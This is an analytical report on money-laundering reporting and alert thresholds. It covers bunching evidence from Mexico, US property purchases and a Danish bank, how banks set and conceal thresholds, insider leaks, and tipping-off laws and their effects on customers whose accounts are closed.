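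Counting deposits below a threshold can also miss much of the response. Cash deposits rose by 34 percent right after the repeal. Bachas and colleagues found that in the first year some of the increase came from businesses switching back from electronic payments, but in the longer run almost all of it was cash they would otherwise have kept outside the banks. A business that kept its cash in a safe while the tax was in force would not have appeared in the cluster.

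People may cluster only slightly around a threshold even when they know and care about it. The same bank charged shops 359 pesos a month for a card terminal unless their card sales reached 25,000 pesos. Business owners in focus groups knew about the fee, yet the excess just above the line was only about a quarter of one 100-peso bin. Shops have less control over how many customers pay by card than over how much cash they take to the bank.

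### Home purchases without a mortgage

The main evidence against a strong response to reporting thresholds comes from the US housing market. In 2016 FinCEN began using geographic targeting orders to cover homes that companies bought without a mortgage. Title insurers, which protect buyers against ownership disputes, had to report the companies' real owners if the price was above a published threshold. The threshold was initially $1 million in Miami-Dade County and $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN later added other counties and eventually lowered the threshold to $300,000 in all of them.

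Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, looked for bunching below five of these thresholds. They sorted company purchases without a mortgage into $25,000 price bands and compared the period when each order was in force with the years before it. They saw no strong evidence of bunching at any of them, but they judged this from graphs and did not estimate b, so there is no standard error to show how much bunching they could have missed.

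To check that home prices can bunch at all, the researchers used the same data to look at New York's "mansion tax", a 1 percent tax on homes sold for $1 million or more. Sales clustered clearly just below $1 million, which shows that buyers and sellers can adjust a price when they want to. But the tax gave every buyer near the line a reason to do so, because it was $10,000 on a $1 million sale and nothing on a sale at $999,999. The reporting orders mattered mainly to buyers who wanted to stay anonymous. If only a few in every hundred did, they could all have moved below the threshold without visibly changing the graphs.

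Collin and colleagues also found no clear fall in the number of purchases that the orders targeted. Their main estimate was a drop of about 4 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of nearly a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. Hundtofte and Rantala had reported a fall of about 70 percent in a 2018 study, but Collin and colleagues think that study misidentified which buyers were companies. Collin and colleagues also did not find that buyers had switched to trusts, which the orders did not cover, or to mortgages from banks with poor compliance records.

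They give two possible reasons for the lack of a response. There may have been too few criminal buyers to affect the totals, or the orders may have been too weakly enforced to worry them. They prefer the second explanation and have some good evidence for it:

- Title insurers had filed 23,659 reports by August 2019, but the researchers counted at least 26,415 purchases that should have led to one, even without complete data for Texas.
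- FinCEN had checked only one title insurer's compliance, three years after the first order.
- The orders contained no clear way to verify the owners' names.
- As of 2020, officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of the reports.

A buyer who expected nobody to check the name on the report had little reason to negotiate a lower price.

The evidence against the first explanation is weaker. About 37 percent of the reports named someone who also appeared in a suspicious activity report (SAR), but banks may file SARs on large transfers by companies whether or not there is a crime. Nearly 7 percent involved people or companies linked to open FBI cases, which suggests that some suspects went ahead and let the title insurer report them. That fits weak enforcement. But if a similar number of suspects had stopped buying, the total would have fallen by about 7 percent, well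 within the study's margin of error. Both explanations may be partly right.

According to press and industry reports, FinCEN lowered the threshold to $300,000 in a confidential order to title insurers in 2018, about six months before it announced the change. Collin and colleagues repeated their analysis using the earlier date and still found no effect on purchases. This is weak evidence about the effect of secret thresholds, because buyers could hardly respond to an order they had not heard of, and most of them had not responded to the published orders either.

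### The missing estimate for $10,000

There appears to be no public estimate of bunching in US cash deposits around $10,000, even though that is probably the best-known reporting threshold. FinCEN's reports could not easily provide one, because most deposits below the threshold appear in the government's data only if a bank found them suspicious. A researcher would need a bank's full records, which Jensen and colleagues had when they tested a Danish bank's secret thresholds.

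The indirect evidence makes some bunching very likely. Banks report hundreds of thousands of suspected structuring cases a year, and people responded to published lines on cryptocurrency exchanges and in Mexico. Nershi expects thresholds in banking to have a similar effect. But none of this gives a reliable figure for the share of deposits involved. A 25 percent excess on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2020 is weak evidence about restaurants and car dealers depositing banknotes, particularly because splitting up cash to avoid a report is a crime and bank staff look out for it.

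The rule would also complicate the estimate. Banks add up a customer's cash over the day, so a researcher would have to do the same, or two $6,000 deposits would look like ordinary transactions well below the line. Deposits of exactly $10,000 would need separate treatment because they are both round and exempt. And since banks watch for amounts close to the threshold, some people avoiding a report will choose much smaller ones. The method would count these as normal, so it could underestimate avoidance.

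A change in the threshold would allow a much better test. If the Treasury raises the $10,000 line, as it has been considering, a bank could compare its deposits before and after. Deposits kept below $10,000 to avoid the report should spread out or move towards the new line, as they did in Mexico, while those that reflect ordinary takings or round numbers should stay where they were. Before making the change, the Treasury could ask a few large banks to keep the necessary records.

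### Why bunching cannot identify an offender

Bunching is a property of a large group of transactions. In the worked example, 10,000 of the 12,500 transactions in the ten bins would have been there anyway, so an investigator who picked one at random would have an 80 percent chance of choosing one that had nothing to do with the threshold. At Coinmetro, about six in every seven trades just below the line were part of the excess, but even there the data don't show which ones.

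B also counts transactions rather than people. One customer who splits a $5,000 trade into six smaller ones adds six trades below the line, so a large excess could come from a few busy customers. Nershi's data did not include customers' names, so she could not tell whether this had happened.

Someone who adjusted a transaction may have had an innocent reason. In the 2020 draft, Nershi accepts that some customers avoid screening to protect their privacy, but thinks most people would not bother unless they had something to hide, because the check is quick and done only once. That may underestimate how much some people dislike handing over their details. Bank staff told GAO about customers who cancelled or split lawful cash transactions for this reason, and people who choose cryptocurrency may care about privacy more than most.

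A customer who trades $950 on a cryptocurrency exchange to avoid an identity check may not have broken any law. Structuring cash at a US bank is a crime, but whether a customer has committed it depends on that customer's purpose, and an excess of deposits by thousands of other people just below the reporting threshold isn't evidence of that purpose.

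## Secret alert thresholds inside banks

The published threshold is the same for everyone, but each bank sets its own alert thresholds and can change them without telling its customers. Jensen and colleagues tested whether launderers had discovered two of these thresholds at a Danish bank and found no sign that they had. The significance of that result depends on how banks use the thresholds and how many people see them.

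### From transaction to report

The restaurant owner's transfer to her new supplier triggered a rule in her bank's monitoring software. Such a rule might flag a single large payment, a high total over several days, or an amount unusual for the account.

After the software raises an alert, an employee checks whether the payment has an ordinary explanation. The bank closes the alert if it no longer finds the payment suspicious. Otherwise, it generally has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Larger banks may split the review into stages. TD Bank, for example, had one queue for first reviews and another for further investigation, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). It had too few staff to keep up, and both queues had long backlogs from 2016 to 2019.

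Some banks use a machine-learned score instead of, or alongside, a rule. The model combines many facts about an account into a number, often between 0 and 1, but the bank still has to set a threshold for review and keep it secret. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) uses two cut-offs, treating likely offenders and likely honest customers separately, to control the rate of false alerts.

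### How a bank chooses the number

Banks have no standard method for setting alert thresholds, according to *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA. They usually first group customers by occupation, type of business or usual transactions, because a transfer that is routine for a car dealer may be strange for a student. They then study each group's past transactions and might set the threshold at a certain percentile, or at a certain number of standard deviations above the average. High-risk customers get stricter thresholds. The banks in the review checked their settings every 12 to 24 months.

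A bank that sets its alert threshold at a percentile is also setting its staff's workload. If it flags the largest 1 percent of a million monthly transfers, it gets 10,000 alerts, whether launderers made ten of those transfers or a thousand. At half an hour each, reviewing the alerts would take about 30 full-time staff.

Most of the work of checking alerts may be wasted. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared a simple rule with a learned model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which about 1,700 were laundering. The rule, which flagged very large amounts and some cross-border transfers, raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering transactions, so fewer than one alert in 280 was correct. The model raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, but it missed 96 percent of the laundering. Its cut-off was very strict, and a lower one would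 have caught more laundering but raised more false alerts.

Banks can check an alert threshold by reviewing transactions just above and just below it. They look at how many existing alerts just above the threshold led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Investigators also review a sample of transactions just below it, which would not normally trigger an alert. If many of these are suspicious, the threshold is probably too high.

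U.S. Bank did this testing and then ignored the results. It limited the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most, and had only about 30 investigators as late as 2012, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In November 2011 its staff reported that half of the below-threshold transactions they sampled over the past year had led to a SAR. Prosecutors gave a range of 25 to 80 percent in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, which would have meant hiring more investigators, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

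When U.S. Bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 extra alerts and filed 2,121 SARs it had previously missed. That is about one SAR for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the tests. The tests covered only transactions just below the alert threshold, where suspicious ones may be more common, and one SAR can cover several alerts. The tests therefore probably overstated how many SARs per alert a much lower threshold would produce.

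The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Statement of facts ING* (2018), based on a criminal inquiry called *Investigation Houston*, describes a similar problem at the Dutch bank ING. For several kinds of warning sign, ING's system stopped after three alerts a day, largely because the bank had too few people to review more. The system ranked accounts by how far a payment departed from their history in percentage terms, so a €10,000 payment in an account that usually handled €100 would rank above a €99 million payment in an account that usually handled €1 million.

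Under a daily maximum like this, whether a payment gets reviewed depends partly on what other customers do that day. A launderer would have found the effective threshold very hard to work out, but only because the bank ignored most of the warning signs.

### Who knows the number

More people see a threshold than the ones who choose it. At one Hong Kong bank, the committee overseeing the monitoring system included people from compliance, technology, operations and the business units. A few banks also brought in outside experts to review their systems. Investigators can often guess a threshold from the alerts they handle.

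Supervisors can test the settings themselves. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) rebuilt banks' rules from their written specifications, ran them, and compared the resulting alerts with those from the banks' own systems. Most of the rules worked as intended.

This kind of check depends on the bank's honesty. U.S. Bank hid its alert limits from its main regulator, and one employee left the staffing constraints out of meeting minutes because he feared the regulator would object. If a bank sets a secret threshold badly and misleads its supervisor, no outsider can object as shop owners did to the $200 threshold at the Mexican border.

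### Testing for a leak in Denmark

Jensen and colleagues reasoned that launderers who knew an alert threshold would split larger sums into amounts just below it, which they call smurfing. This would produce more transactions than expected below the threshold and fewer above it. They tested this at Spar Nord, a bank with about 440,000 customers, using its 2019 records of about 50,000 type A transactions and 250,000 type B transactions, which had different thresholds.

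They first took the natural logarithm of each amount and subtracted the logarithm of the threshold. This puts the threshold at zero and gives equal ratios equal width on the graph, so the distance from 1,000 to 2,000 kroner is the same as from 10,000 to 20,000. Banks handle many small transactions and a few huge ones, and on this scale the amounts roughly form a bell curve. The researchers dropped the smallest and largest 0.1 percent and sorted the rest into bins, with the threshold at the edge of a bin.

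They then fitted a polynomial to the counts, as in other bunching studies, leaving out one bin below the threshold and between one and three bins above it. Their measure, ζ (zeta), adds the differences on both sides of the threshold:

ζ = (actual − expected share below) + (expected − actual share above)

Suppose that, out of 50,000 transactions, the curve predicts 4,000 in the bin below the threshold and 3,000 in the bins above. If the actual counts are 4,400 and 2,800, there are 400 too many below and 200 too few above. These differences add up to 600, so ζ is 600/50,000, or 1.2 percent.

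The researchers used bootstrapping to produce 10,000 estimates, to allow for chance, and counted a result as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95 percent of the estimates were above zero.

They first tried the method on simulated data, creating artificial transactions that resembled the bank's and replacing some of those above the threshold with smaller ones below it, about two for each. When they replaced 0.5 percent of all transactions, every version of the test detected the smurfing. At 0.1 percent, the test missed it in type A, and two of three versions detected it in type B.

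The table gives ζ as a percentage, estimated with two bins above the threshold left out. An estimate counts as evidence only if its lower limit, shown in brackets, is above zero.

| Data | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no smurfing | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.23) |
| Simulated, 0.1 percent smurfed | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5 percent smurfed | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.50 (1.29) |
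| Real transactions, 2019 | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |

No version of the test found smurfing in the real data. The closest result was for type B with only one bin left out above the threshold, where ζ was 0.12 and the lower limit was −0.01.

The bank stopped using the type A threshold sometime in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been staying below the threshold, the pattern of transactions should have changed once it was gone. Jensen and colleagues compared transactions from the month before the change with those from the same month a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They found no significant difference, and comparing two-month periods gave the same result. They did find differences over longer periods, but they think this is because those periods included part of a Covid lockdown.

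### What the Danish result rules out

The type B result is reasonably good evidence that launderers were not smurfing on a large scale just below that threshold. The simulations suggest that if they had smurfed 0.5 percent of transactions, ζ would have been about 1.5 points higher, which the test would have detected easily.

The type A result is much weaker. An estimate of −3.22 means there were fewer transactions below the threshold and more above it than the curve predicted, which is the opposite of smurfing. The curve probably fitted the data badly near the threshold, perhaps because the threshold was a round number. Smurfing that added 1.5 points would have left the estimate at about −1.7, so this version of the test still would not have detected it.

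The second test could easily have missed smurfing too. If the bank handled about 4,000 type A transactions a month, as it did in 2019, the two distributions would have had to differ by about 3 percentage points to give a significant result. Smurfing 0.5 percent of transactions would change the share below the threshold by only about half a percentage point. Launderers would also have had no reason to change their behavior until they learned that the bank had dropped the threshold.

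Even a perfect test would miss launderers who stayed far below any threshold they thought likely. Each bin in the simulations covers roughly a doubling of the amount, so for a hypothetical threshold of 10,000 kroner, the test would look for extra transactions between about 5,000 and 10,000 kroner. A launderer who kept every deposit to 3,000 kroner would not affect the result. Jensen and colleagues assume that launderers who know a threshold will stay close to it, because splitting money into very small amounts takes effort. But Spar Nord also had other rules and models that could flag smaller transactions, so a careful launderer might have stayed well below the threshold even after learning it.

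There may also have been too few smurfs to detect. For type B, 0.1 percent is about 250 transactions a year, and the test only sometimes detected that many. Other launderers may not care about thresholds. In an advisory about professional laundering networks working for Mexican cartels, FinCEN (2025) noted that some people the networks hired deposited large sums of cash regardless of the currency transaction report (CTR) this would trigger. Such depositors may well ignore secret thresholds too.

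Finally, Spar Nord may be unusual, because a bank with worse controls might not have let researchers look for a leak. Jensen was affiliated with both the bank and a university, and the bank had an interest in finding that its thresholds were safe. The paper declares no competing interests and its code is public, but the data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Other banks could run the same test on their own records, preferably with simulations that match their real transactions near the threshold.

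### How secrecy fails

Good evidence shows that launderers recruit bank employees. Ricardo Mayoral, an official at Homeland Security Investigations, told a Senate caucus in *Statement of Ricardo Mayoral* (2024) that laundering networks also try to place their own members in banks, where they watch whether the bank has flagged the network's accounts. Couvée reports in *Banker Prosecutions Raise Concerns of Insider Threat in US, Britain* (2024) that federal investigators warned that launderers had tried to bribe staff for details of how banks monitor transactions. A Justice Department official said her agency had prosecuted five bank and credit union employees in the past year for selling inside information to launderers.

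None of this shows that an alert threshold leaked. In the best-documented cases, insiders gave more direct help. A launderer who moved more than $470 million through TD Bank bribed employees with over $57,000 in gift cards, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice. The former vice president of a Missouri bank pleaded guilty to helping customers evade its controls, partly by accepting forged forms that let them exceed daily transaction limits, according to the IRS's *Former banking executive pleads guilty to evading anti-money laundering regulations*. A launderer with help like this has less need to keep transactions small, so the Danish test would probably not detect such help.

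The closest case to a leaked alert threshold is an allegation about a money transfer company. *When it's your employee who knows where the AML loopholes are*, by the training firm VinciWorks, describes an indictment accusing an employee of keeping transfers below the amount at which the company checked customers' identification. But customers can discover this kind of threshold by noticing when the company asks for identification, so it is much less secret than an alert threshold.

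Software vendors are another possible source of leaks. Many banks buy their monitoring systems, and if several kept the same supplier's default settings, a leak at one could expose the others. U.S. Bank used a commercial package, though it set its own alert limits. Couvée mentions vendors among the people criminals appear to have paid, but the cases in the article all involve bank staff. There appears to be no public case of launderers exploiting a default threshold that several banks shared. Adjusting settings to each bank's customers, as HKMA recommends, would reduce the risk.

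Customers can also learn about a bank's controls from how it treats them. If it asks about one deposit but not another, they may suspect that the amount made the difference, though the employee may have been reacting to something else. The clearest example involves choosing a bank rather than working out a threshold. Reuters quoted Merrick Garland, then US Attorney General, as saying that the launderer who used TD Bank chose it for most of his money because he had found its policies the most permissive.

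Keeping an alert threshold secret does little good if criminals can find a bank that does little monitoring. TD Bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume out of automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024, so no alert threshold applied to those payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The bank also added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022.

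### Are learned scores harder to work out?

A score from a trained model should be harder to work out than a fixed amount because it depends on many things. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes models trained on claims at a Norwegian insurer using 66 pieces of information, including the customer's income, earlier claims and premium payments. If the insurer reviewed the 2 to 6 percent of claims that the best model ranked as most suspicious, it would catch nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases. The insurer would not disclose exactly how many claims it could review.

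Someone who found out that number still wouldn't know how their claim would rank. The ranking also depends on other people's claims, so the same claim might be reviewed one month and not the next. ING's daily maximum had a similar effect, but with a good model, the limited reviews would go to the most suspicious cases.

Other scores may need less secrecy because the behaviour they detect is hard to avoid. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) scores an account by the pattern of transfers around it, looking for money that spreads out through several accounts and comes together again. A launderer who knows how the method works would still have to move the money differently to benefit, because making each transfer smaller doesn't remove that pattern. When the researchers combined this score with other models, about 70 percent of the alerts were correct for most of the patterns tested on synthetic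 data.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether offenders can work out a learned score. Their chances probably depend largely on how much feedback they get. A bank customer usually hears nothing about an alert, whereas an insurance customer finds out when the company rejects a claim. An insider could also reveal which facts lower a score, much as he could reveal a fixed threshold. One Hong Kong bank uses a learned score to dismiss low-risk alerts automatically, but its staff check a sample of them, which gives the bank some chance of noticing if launderers have learned how to keep their scores low.

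## Why banks may not reveal suspicion, and what silence costs customers

When the restaurant owner's bank reviewed her transfer to the new supplier, it did not tell her which alert threshold the payment had exceeded or that an employee had examined her account. Tipping off means unlawfully revealing to a customer or third party that someone has reported or is examining a suspicion. The main laws against it therefore protect the secrecy of the bank's review, but do not mention alert thresholds.

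A bank that published its alert threshold would help launderers, but it probably would not be tipping anyone off, because the threshold reveals nothing about any particular person. Laws against tipping off still make the threshold harder to discover, because customers don't get the feedback on individual cases that they could use to work it out.

Banks can speak freely about currency transaction reports (CTRs) because these record an amount of cash rather than a suspicion. The teller could tell the owner about the CTR on her $10,400 deposit, but could not have mentioned a suspicious activity report (SAR) about it.

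### What five sets of rules forbid

Many countries follow a standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). In Recommendation 21, FATF (2012) asks countries to prohibit financial institutions from disclosing that they are reporting a suspicious transaction. It also asks countries to protect institutions and their staff from legal liability for reports they file in good faith, even if no crime took place.

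The US ban is in 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), which Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) reproduces. The UK's is in section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, headed *Tipping off*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly in every member state from July 2027. Australia rewrote its offence in March 2025, and AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, explains the new version in its guidance, *Tipping off*.

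| Rule | What it forbids people to reveal | Who it binds | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 21 | That they are filing a report or related information | Financial institutions and their staff; a further recommendation adds lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others | Sharing within a financial group | Left to each country |
| United States, 5318(g)(2) | To anyone involved in a transaction, that someone has reported it | Institutions, their current and former staff and contractors, and officials who know of the report | Disclosures that officials' duties require; banks may discuss the underlying transactions | Civil: $25,000, or the amount involved up to $100,000 if that is more. Criminal: $250,000 and five years in prison |
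| UK, section 333A | A report, or an actual or planned investigation, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation | Anyone who learned of it through regulated business, such as banking or many kinds of legal work | Supervisors; crime detection; lawyers dissuading clients from crime | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
| EU, Article 73 | That a business is assessing or has assessed transactions for suspicion, is sending a report, or may be analysing possible laundering | Banks and other regulated businesses, their staff and agents | Authorities; the same group; other firms handling the same transaction; lawyers and similar professionals dissuading clients | Left to national law under a companion directive |
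| Australia, section 123 | A report, a duty to report or an official demand for information, if this could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation | Current and former reporting businesses, their staff and agents | Lawyers and accountants dissuading clients; most disclosures to authorities or for managing risk | Two years in prison, 120 penalty units (a fine), or both |

The US penalties are for wilful violations, and the Treasury adjusts the civil amounts, given here as GovInfo prints them, for inflation.

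The rules differ most over whether a disclosure must be harmful to be illegal. The UK and Australia punish only disclosures that threaten an investigation, while the US and EU bans apply regardless of the effect. The EU's ban is the broadest because it also covers the bank's own assessment. An EU bank employee would break Article 73 by telling the restaurant owner that software had flagged her transfer and a colleague was checking it for money laundering, even if the colleague found nothing wrong. A US employee could say more, because the statute protects the report and US agencies confirmed in 2026 that banks may discuss the transactions behind one.

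### How the British courts read the offence

In June 2018 an investigator from the UK's Serious Fraud Office called William Osmond, a solicitor. The agency suspected money laundering in the purchase of a house in Mayfair, for which £4 million had passed through his firm's bank account. Osmond told his client the next day and flew to Malta a week after the call to discuss it with him. The two then worked out how to answer the investigators' questions. A jury convicted Osmond of tipping off, and of forgery for inventing a backdated letter. He received a nine-month suspended sentence.

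In *R v William Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal refused Osmond permission to appeal. It was the first case under this part of section 333A to reach the court, and the Law Gazette reports that Osmond is believed to be the first solicitor prosecuted for the offence. The judges held that prosecutors do not have to prove that a disclosure damaged an investigation, only that it was likely to do so when it was made. They thought telling the target would almost always meet this test, because he might destroy evidence or flee.

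Osmond also argued that his client already knew about the investigation, a widely reported inquiry into a mining company. The judges rejected this argument because the client had not known that investigators were looking at the house. The same reasoning would apply at a bank. A customer may already know that banks monitor payments, but she learns something new if an employee tells her that the bank has reported last Tuesday's transfer.

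Under section 333D, *Other permitted disclosures etc*, people do not commit the tipping-off offence if they neither know nor suspect that what they reveal is likely to harm an investigation. The trial judge told Osmond's jury that it had to be sure he knew or suspected this. The law firm Burges Salmon makes the offence sound stricter than it is by warning, in *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, that it requires neither intent nor recklessness. The firm also points out that, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company may now be guilty if one of its senior managers tips someone off.

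Bank employees therefore have good reason to say as little as possible, because they risk prison and may expose the bank to prosecution if they say too much, while saying too little is not a crime. Customers suffer most of the harm when employees are too cautious.

### The case for silence

According to the EU regulation's preamble, the authorities need confidentiality to freeze and seize criminal money. A customer who learns about a report can move funds out of reach within minutes. Under the regulation, a bank must therefore hold a payment it suspects until it has filed a report. If the bank hears nothing from the authorities within three working days, it may assess the risk and let the payment through.

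A blocked payment can itself warn the customer, so the regulation also allows a bank to process a payment it thinks is criminal if stopping it would probably hamper efforts to pursue the suspects. The bank must then report the payment immediately afterwards.

Silence also protects the people who file reports. A customer of a small branch might guess which employee had reported him. The European Union's *Article 36 Confidentiality of reporting* (2024), part of the companion directive, requires the agencies that receive reports to protect the identity of the businesses and employees who send them. Without this protection, staff might be afraid to report dangerous customers.

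The preamble also mentions reputation, noting that "A suspicious transaction is not an indication of criminal activity". If a bank told an employer or a neighbour about a report, it could damage an innocent person's reputation. This is a good reason to keep the report from third parties, but not from the customer, who might well prefer to know in order to correct a mistake.

AUSTRAC uses an invented example to show the danger of warning a suspect. A man at a pub feeds large amounts of cash into gambling machines and cashes out without playing. An employee who is friendly with him mentions that the pub may report him, and he moves to another state. The example is plausible, but it doesn't show how often warnings ruin real investigations. That is hard to measure because investigators may never learn why a suspect disappeared.

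The need to protect investigations becomes a weaker reason for secrecy as time passes. AUSTRAC says that a disclosure is generally unlikely to prejudice an investigation that has already finished. The US statute applies whether or not a disclosure would prejudice an investigation, and it binds employees even after they leave the bank. Telling a customer whom investigators cleared ten years ago that she had been reported would pose little risk to their work, but her bank is still barred from telling her.

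### Accounts closed without reasons

A bank that suspects a customer may close her account as well as report her. If the restaurant owner lost her account, she could miss wage and rent payments while she looked for another bank. If the bank gives no reason, she can't tell whether it misread her deposits, confused her with someone else or closed her account because it was unprofitable.

Tipping-off laws can lead banks to stay silent even where the law does not strictly require it. Before March 2025, Australia banned disclosing any information from which someone could reasonably infer that a business had filed a report. According to Mondaq's *Compliance crossroads*, it became common for businesses to write into their terms that they could act without giving reasons. Such terms apply to every customer, including the many whom the business never reports.

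The reform removed the ban on anything that hinted at a report, but explaining decisions to customers was not its main purpose. AUSTRAC said at the time that the new offence strikes a better balance between protecting investigations and allowing industry to collaborate against crime. Its guidance still advises businesses to give customers genuine reasons that do not mention suspicion. For a closure, these might be that:

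- the customer's activities fall outside the business's appetite for risk;
- the customer did not answer requests for information satisfactorily or in time; or
- the business has decided not to pay for the extra controls the account would need.

Some of these reasons are more useful to customers than others. If the bank tells a customer that she failed to send an invoice, she can find the invoice, but if it tells her that she is outside its "risk appetite", she can do nothing about it, even though the reason is true.

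Customers have a better chance of correcting a mistake before the bank has formed a suspicion. In another of AUSTRAC's examples, a bank notices that a man with a part-time job has started receiving many small transfers and withdrawing a lot of cash. It asks him where the money came from, explaining that it has to follow up on significant changes in account activity. This isn't tipping off, and an honest customer could resolve the concern with a good answer. The Gambling Commission's *The prevention of money laundering and combating the financing of terrorism* similarly accepts that British casinos can ask tactful, reasonable questions. But a customer who doesn't realise how much depends on her answer may ignore the question or reply carelessly.

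British law also allows one specific disclosure when the authorities ask a court to extend the period during which a bank must hold suspicious money. The bank may tell the customer about the application, but only what she needs to know about it. By then she has usually noticed that her money is frozen, so there is less secrecy left to protect.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Most alerts do not lead to a report, and a customer loses nothing when an employee looks at her payment and closes the case. Customers are harmed when a bank wrongly files a report, freezes money or closes an account, but there is no reliable count of how often this happens.

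Official statistics are unlikely to measure the harm that reporting does to customers. FATF asks countries to count the reports they receive, the investigations and convictions that follow, and the property they seize. It does not ask how many accounts banks closed or how many reports were about people who had done nothing wrong. A government that collected only FATF's figures could measure some of the benefits of reporting but not the harm to customers.

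Together, the two halves of Recommendation 21 also make mistakes harder to correct. The customer has the most reason to correct a report but does not know it exists, and the bank has little reason to recheck it because it is not liable for reports filed in good faith. Each half makes sense alone; without the protection from liability, for example, staff would file fewer useful reports because any mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

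A mistake can also spread, because the EU regulation lets banks share information about risky customers in official partnerships. One bank could therefore learn of another's suspicion while the customer did not. However, a bank must make its own assessment before it acts on shared information, and it may share the details of a suspicion report only if the agency that received the report agrees. The regulation's preamble adds that nobody should lose access to basic financial services because of shared information.

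### Who gets flagged more often

People who send money to relatives abroad, run cash businesses or have irregular incomes may trigger alerts more often because their transactions look more like money laundering, even if they are no more likely to commit a crime.

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 customers who regularly send money abroad and 90,000 who don't. One in 1,000 customers in each group is a launderer, and the bank's software flags half of them. It also flags 5 percent of the honest customers who send money abroad, but only 1 percent of the honest customers who don't.

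| | Send money abroad | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Launderers flagged | 5 | 45 |
| Honest customers flagged | About 500 | About 900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 21 |

An honest customer who sends money abroad is five times as likely to be flagged as one who doesn't. If the bank closes the accounts of one in ten of the honest customers it flags, it closes about 50 accounts in the smaller group, who send money abroad, and 90 in the larger group, who don't. Customers can't see this pattern, because those who lose an account know only that their own was closed, and those who keep theirs don't know that the bank flagged them.

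The EU regulation addresses part of this problem by forbidding decisions based on sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, that would lead to discriminatory outcomes. Its preamble lists account closure as one of the risks. But the software in the example looks at foreign transfers, not sensitive data. Such transfers may be a legitimate sign of risk, and may also be much more common among immigrants. To decide whether the software's rule is fair, somebody has to compare how often it is wrong for each group.

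Automated systems outside banking show that the danger is real. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* lists welfare fraud systems in Amsterdam and the UK that fell short on matters such as transparency and due process, and a system in Japan that wrongly flagged families for child abuse investigations. These cases are weak evidence of how often banks make similar mistakes. Banks have the advantage that a person usually reviews an alert before the bank acts, but the reviewer may be hurried and sees only the customers the software has selected.

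### Is it fair to keep a limit secret?

A published limit gives people fair notice because everyone can look up the same number and find out what will happen before they act. People can also object to the limit, as shop owners near the Mexican border did to the $200 reporting threshold.

Everyone can look up the $10,000 threshold, but most honest customers have no use for it, while a launderer can plan around it. Publication also casts suspicion on people whose ordinary takings fall just below the threshold, which is why US regulators had to explain in October 2025 that such a deposit does not by itself require a suspicious activity report (SAR). Someone who has heard about the $10,000 report, but doesn't know that splitting up cash to avoid it is a crime, may commit an offence that a customer who had never heard of the report would not.

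Secret limits seem to treat people as objects to be sorted rather than as adults who can follow or dispute a rule. This objection is strong when the limit works like a rule. If a bank closed every account that received more than a secret amount from abroad, customers would lose their accounts for breaking a rule they had no way to obey.

An ordinary alert threshold is different, because exceeding it is lawful and leads only to a review. The restaurant owner would gain almost nothing from knowing the number, since she would still have to pay her supplier. She could even be worse off if she split the payment to avoid a review and the bank took that as a sign of laundering. Secrecy also stops dishonest customers from gaining an advantage over honest ones, as long as it works. If launderers bribe a bank employee for the number, they gain that advantage, because honest customers still don't know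 it.

How much notice is fair therefore depends on what happens when a customer crosses the threshold. Customers can reasonably do without knowing a threshold that only triggers a review, but they have a strong claim to a reason when the bank freezes their money or closes their account. Tipping-off law often prevents banks from giving that reason, though it leaves them free to disclose the threshold, which customers hardly need. Most of the partial remedies keep the threshold secret and try to give customers a better explanation, or at least someone to check the decision for them.

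### The UK's new rules on closing accounts

The UK now requires banks to explain more account closures. A payment provider must give 90 days' notice, instead of two months, before it ends an open-ended contract, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). Taylor Wessing (2025) says the notice must be in writing and give reasons detailed enough for the customer to understand the decision. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence behind new regulations, the provider must also tell customers about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

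These rules took effect on 28 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *In a nutshell new termination provisions for PSR contracts*, 2026). They cover ordinary bank accounts, electronic money accounts and card payment services for shops, but they have three large gaps.

The longer notice and the duty to give reasons apply only to contracts customers entered into on or after that date. Someone who opened an account in 2019 and still uses it has no new right to an explanation. The share of customers with the new protection will grow as people open accounts, but many people keep the same account for decades.

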